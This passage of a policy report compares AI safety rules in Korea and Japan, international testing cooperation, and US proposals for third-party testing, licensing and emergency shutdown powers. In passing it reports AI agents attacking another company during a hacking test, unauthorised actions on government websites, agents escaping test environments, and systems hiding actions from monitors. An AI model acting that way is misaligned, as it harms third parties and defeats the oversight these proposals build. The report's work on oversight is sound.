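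The penalties are small and indirect. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the safety duties and order the company to stop or correct it. The company faces a fine only if it ignores the order. The maximum is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, whereas California can fine a developer up to $1 million. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, and said it would investigate only in serious cases, such as deaths. The earliest fines could therefore come in late January 2027.

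The threshold could also miss capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 of 2025 used about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion). A successor would need more than 30 times as much computing to reach the Korean threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have used far more than K2, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a fixed threshold does not account for this.

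South Korea also has a testing institute, the AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024 within a public electronics research institute. The AI Basic Act gives such an institute a legal basis but does not require developers to let it test models before release. Korea's main advantage over Britain is that the ministry has a legal right to some information about the largest models, though it can do little with that information yet.

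### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act carries no penalties. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it was fully in force by that September. The act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, calls for a national AI plan and directs companies to cooperate with government measures. If an AI system infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice. Penalties under existing laws, such as those on hacking and personal data, still apply.

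The law does not define a frontier model or require tests before release. Companies get more practical help from official guidelines and from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024. The institute published guides that year on what to examine in an AI system and how to attack one in a test. A company new to AI may learn a lot from these guides, but a company that has trained a frontier model will usually already have more advanced methods.

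Japan has relatively few frontier developers, and its government wants more investment in AI, so a light law makes economic sense. The light law also makes Japan dependent on reviews elsewhere. If an American company and the US government miss a hazard, no Japanese rule provides for a second review before the model reaches Japanese customers. Japanese officials could ask for access, but a foreign company could refuse without legal consequences.

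### Testing together

Testing bodies from ten governments first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

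The network's joint exercises have concentrated on testing methods:

- **November 2024:** Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the same kinds of tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in how each team set up the tests changed the results.
- **Early 2025:** A larger group tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, to see how well safeguards worked outside English.
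- **July 2025:** Members tested AI agents. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered hacking.

These exercises are useful but modest, because they used models that were already public and no release depended on them. The first produced the most important finding, because two governments that cannot get the same score from the same model will struggle to trust each other's verdicts. Governments need to agree on details such as prompts, tools and the number of attempts before they can agree on what a score means.

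Language is also a safety issue. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, an attacker needs only a translation tool. A review in one country can miss this problem, which a network with members on several continents is well placed to find.

The network cannot require anything of developers or its own members. In September 2026, the White House asked two companies to keep models from AISI, which coordinates the network, even though the United States is a member. China's absence is just as serious a weakness, since Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. China has had a loose counterpart since February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which other institutes could talk to.

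### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

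The testing promise adds little to the Seoul commitments of 2024, because each company still decides when a test is needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires more.

Shared alerts could be more valuable. The attack on Hugging Face, the Austrian wiki and Anthropic's unauthorised actions on government websites became known piecemeal, sometimes weeks or months late. If one developer finds that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, others using similar environments need to know within days, but without a deadline the developer can take as long as it likes to tell them.

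The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories therefore do not include the two countries where companies build most frontier models or one of the three leading American developers. A smaller group can still test an alert system and invite others later, but that system would not have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published five days earlier.

### Does one country's test count in another?

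Governments have no general agreement to accept each other's tests of frontier models, so a good result in one place does not excuse a developer from its duties in another. Suppose an American developer plans to launch the same model in the United States, Britain, the EU, South Korea and Japan. It may give the American government up to 30 days of access and offer the model to Britain's AISI. It must assess the model and send a report to the EU's AI Office. If the model is above the South Korean threshold, the developer must also send its results to the South Korean government. Japan requires no separate test.

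In practice, several governments can use the same evidence. The developer can describe AISI's findings in its report to the EU, and Korean officials can read them. AISI might even qualify as one of the independent outside testers that the EU's Code calls for, since it has the expertise and does not depend on developers for money. But the Code does not automatically recognise AISI or any other foreign institute, so the developer would have to argue that AISI qualifies.

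Mutual recognition already exists in other industries. The EU and the United States accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories, although each still decides which medicines to approve. They first spent several years examining each other's inspection systems. Governments could similarly share measurements from AI tests while each decides what level of risk to accept.

Recognition would save scarce testers a great deal of repeated work. But if every country relied on one institute and that institute stopped a test too early, they would all make the same mistake. Irregular and AISI reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, and readers learned more from the disagreement than they would have from either result alone. Two independent tests are probably worthwhile for the most dangerous models, while one could be enough for lower-risk models.

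Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. The US government's hacking benchmark is classified, so a foreign regulator cannot check what a pass means and may not learn that a model has failed. Britain could share results more easily with close intelligence partners than with the whole network. China and the United States are unlikely to accept each other's certificates for any model that either sees as important to national security. They could still agree on something narrower, such as how to warn each other when a dangerous model escapes its developer's control.

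## Proposals for a standing review process and the objections to them

Most American proposals for a permanent review process follow one of four designs. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in an essay that Just Security quotes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a government licence could work. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would rely on licensed private verifiers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary, strictly limited power to restrict a model.

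| Design | Trigger | Tester | Time | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing (Anthropic's version) | Over 10^25 training operations, at a company with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer, then an independent evaluator | No fixed period | Fines, a bar on further models, or limits on released ones |
| Government licence | Training a model, publishing its weights or offering access | The developer, with an agency judging the evidence | Until the agency decides | No release |
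| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Over 10^26 operations, at a company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A private firm with a government licence | Continuous, with reports at least every six months | Recommended repairs, or referral to the Commerce Secretary if the danger is imminent |
| Emergency power (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody, before a first order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Suspension or restriction |

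### Testing by outside experts

Amodei wants outsiders to test models for four hazards: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compares this testing to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspecting aircraft designs before they enter service.

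The requirements in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) are looser than the comparison suggests. The developer tests its own models and publishes a system card when it puts a materially more capable one on general release. At least every six months, it also publishes a report on the risks from all its models. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the strongest models reviews the report and publishes its opinion. The framework does not require the evaluator to examine each new model before release, nor does it require a system card for a limited release like that of Mythos Preview.

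A government agency could step in on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards on.

Anthropic suggests several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court for any penalty, treat equally capable models alike, and refrain from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The last limit would protect a company from a hostile official, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if the developer and the evaluator both missed a hazard.

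OpenAI published a rival proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

### A government licence

Mark and Scher describe three American precedents for licensing. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and then separately certifies the manufacture of copies. The FDA follows a drug from laboratory work through human trials to approval and later monitoring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. It also requires features that prevent accidents.

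An AI agency could similarly require permission to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it. Before training starts, the developer would have to argue that the model will be safe. This would close the gap around internal use, but every delay or mistake by the agency would hold up a product.

None of the three main proposals in Congress goes this far, perhaps because strict AI bills are hard to pass. In the states, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026).

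### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office says the act would give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would license private verifiers to audit large developers. The act would also override state laws aimed at AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft.

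In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act. It has three levels of duty:

- **All developers of models above 10^26 operations** must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
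- **Very large developers** must also hire a licensed verifier, which assesses whether their precautions are good enough, including for models that only their own staff use.

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no number for either, so two verifiers could easily disagree. Each developer picks its own verifier and would presumably pay it. A verifier that is too lenient can lose its licence, but people harmed by a model it assessed can sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

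Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers is better than writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. This is a good argument because tests go out of date quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that private firms can never replace the government's authority to act when they fail. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by giving the Commerce Secretary an emergency power.

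Verification would start late under the bill. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to use a verifier until a year after the first one with room for clients was licensed. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials licensed that verifier on the day the rules were due, the requirement could start as late as mid-2028. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI gives, it would grow about 14-fold over those 18 months.

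The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety information, hire auditors or report incidents. In their summary, the sponsors name California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. The ban would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so for some months neither the states nor the federal government might be able to enforce a framework. States could still use general laws, such as those California used to sue OpenAI.

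The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill, deals with models already in use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents.

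These incidents include deaths, economic damage, and cases where a system hides an action from a monitor, even if no harm results. They exclude anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Hugging Face attack did not count, because it began in a hacking test. The government could reply that the test ended once the agents attacked another company.

Congress has made little progress on these proposals. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who had helped release the June draft, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills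 that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Limits on an emergency power

The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule it. These limits would apply whichever legal power the government used and would also cover open-weight models.

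The FRONTIER Act would put some limits on the Commerce Secretary's orders. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A first, provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding, but the Secretary would have to give reasons for it and state the conditions for ending it. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

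However, the public would see only final orders. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on some constitutional claims, and Congress would have no special power to overrule either kind of order. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could begin and end without being published or reviewed by a judge. Publishing the reasons for provisional orders, with sensitive details removed, would partly fix this with little downside.

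The bill would probably have prevented the Fable 5 order. Weaker models could find the same flaws, so it is hard to claim that the jailbreak created an imminent catastrophe. The bill also makes its emergency power the only lawful way to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. Officials could still try to get around this restriction by citing a lesser security concern under export law.

### A threshold crossed two weeks before launch

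Suppose a very large American developer plans to launch a hosted model on day 14. On day 0 its tests show that the model can take over a hardened corporate network, which puts it above the hacking threshold.

The table assumes that each law is already in force. Where a proposal sets no deadline, it assumes that an outside test takes 18 days, as SecureBio's review did, and that a licensing agency has 30 days to decide. It also assumes that a verifier reaches its conclusion on day 3 and that Commerce issues any emergency order on day 7.

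| Design | Before the planned launch | Earliest launch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing, as in Anthropic's framework | The developer prepares a system card | Day 14 | The evaluator may not review the model until the next six-monthly risk report |
| Third-party testing before release, as with aircraft | The evaluator starts on day 1 | Day 19 | The agency can block the launch if the result is bad |
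| Government licence | The developer sends the agency the result on day 0 | Day 30, if the agency agrees | A refusal keeps the model off the market |
| Licensed verifier, danger not imminent | The verifier reports by day 10 that the precautions are no longer adequate | Day 14 | The developer answers by day 17, the verifier responds by day 24, and Commerce gets both by day 31 |
| Emergency order | The verifier alerts Commerce by day 6, and Commerce issues an order on day 7 | When the order allows | Commerce rules on any appeal by day 47, and the order lapses by day 52 unless a final one replaces it |
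| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, because a test result is not an incident | Day 14 | Homeland Security can act only after an incident |

The Center for American Progress does not propose specific deadlines. Under its proposal, the developer could go to court as soon as it received an emergency order, without waiting for a final one.

The licensed-verifier design has a weakness when a danger is serious but not imminent. The developer can launch on day 14, three days before it has to answer the verifier's report that its precautions are inadequate. The bill contains no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice, though later regulations might require repairs. Pausing the launch until the verifier gives its second opinion would delay this model by at most ten days.

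Even the 30-day licence would have delayed GPT-6 Astra by only three days if the review had started when OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical for hacking, because OpenAI released it 27 days after that announcement. A licence can delay a release for much longer if officials can extend the deadline or do not have one.

### Objections to discretion and secrecy

The Cato Institute argues that officials with power over releases would favour some companies and punish others. It says that the FDA could demand extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and that the temptation would be greater with AI because models produce speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival his family has invested in.

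Cato nevertheless considers the present informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A formal process must be based on technical grounds and specific risks, and it gives companies reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal. Cato wants Congress to create a statutory regime that covers only significant risks. Its argument therefore applies most strongly to officials who can act without published criteria. The FRONTIER Act does not remove this danger, because it gives the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who can overrule the department's AI security chief.

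Cato also calls drug-style approval undesirable for a field that moves this fast. The FDA's timetable would not work for AI. The agency aims to decide on most new drugs in roughly ten months, and in that time the length of the hacking tasks models can complete would more than quadruple. Unlike an approved drug, a model can also change with every update. But the case for some outside check is at least as strong for AI, because a hacking model endangers people who never chose to use it, while a drug mainly endangers the patients who take it.

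#### Would review be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts are very suspicious of such rules, so a developer might argue that the First Amendment forbids the government from holding back a model's release.

The closest parallel is a 1990s case about encryption. The US government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before exporting an encryption program he had written, and he sued. A federal district court held that software could be protected speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

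Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but not its weights. Even if courts protected models, they think a licensing system would probably survive if it had proper procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

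They see a bigger obstacle in administrative law. Courts expect Congress to authorise major new powers clearly, so an agency could not base a licensing system on an old statute. Even with a new law, the agency would have to write rules through a slow public process while models kept improving. Neither problem rules out a review process, but both make it risky for a president to improvise one.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers challenge the emergency power itself as unconstitutional at any time. It is less clear that they could immediately challenge a provisional order on the grounds that it punishes them for their political views, the kind of claim Anthropic won against the Pentagon in August. Congress should add that right explicitly.

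#### Would it protect the largest companies?

Large developers can afford lawyers and testers more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would benefit if strict rules kept rivals out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted, on the day Amodei published his essay, that Anthropic would be accused of seeking this advantage. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's proposals as partly a tool for strengthening the company's market position.

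The thresholds address much of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies with billions of dollars in revenue would need a verifier. If anything, the bill exempts too many companies, because a start-up with no revenue yet could spend $10 billion on a dangerous model without needing one. Anthropic's framework would cover that start-up because a company can qualify through either revenue or research spending.

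Secret rules, like the current federal framework, are a bigger threat to small developers than published thresholds.

### Objections to review itself

#### Foreign and open-weight models

Even with published rules and fair hearings, an American review would delay American models while Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models, continued to release theirs.

The size of the problem depends on how long the review takes. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model is four to seven months behind in hacking, so a ten-month review would use up the whole lead, while a one-month review would leave most of it. Losing the lead is therefore a strong argument against copying the FDA's timetable but a fairly weak one against a short review with a firm deadline.

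The FRONTIER Act covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". This could include a Chinese developer with American customers, but American officials would struggle to inspect its laboratories. For American developers, publishing a model's weights counts as a substantial change and requires a new report. An emergency order would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

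Review therefore needs to be combined with defences that work regardless of who built the model. Anthropic proposes securing widely used software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures take years, so they are not a reason to delay testing.

#### Too few testers

All four designs need skilled testers, who are scarce. Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with PhDs in AI go into government.

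The shortage looks manageable. Eight developers each releasing a major model every two and a half months would produce about 38 models a year. At 18 days per model, checking them all for one hazard would keep two teams busy all year without a break. Checking for four hazards would take about eight teams, plus people to build new tests.

The draft Great American AI Act would help by giving CAISI $100 million a year, more than the $84 million the Institute for Progress says the centre needs, and by letting it pay experts above normal government rates. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable budget. It relies on private firms to meet the demand, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether enough such firms exist.

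If private firms do the testing, developers may choose whichever one asks the least of them, a further problem that Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping." Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging.

Until there are enough testers, any law with a deadline also needs a rule for when no qualified tester is free. Letting the release go ahead would allow developers to gain from a shortage, while delaying it could leave small developers waiting behind larger customers. The fairest solution is probably to have government testers step in when no private tester is available, and to test the models with the most dangerous abilities first.
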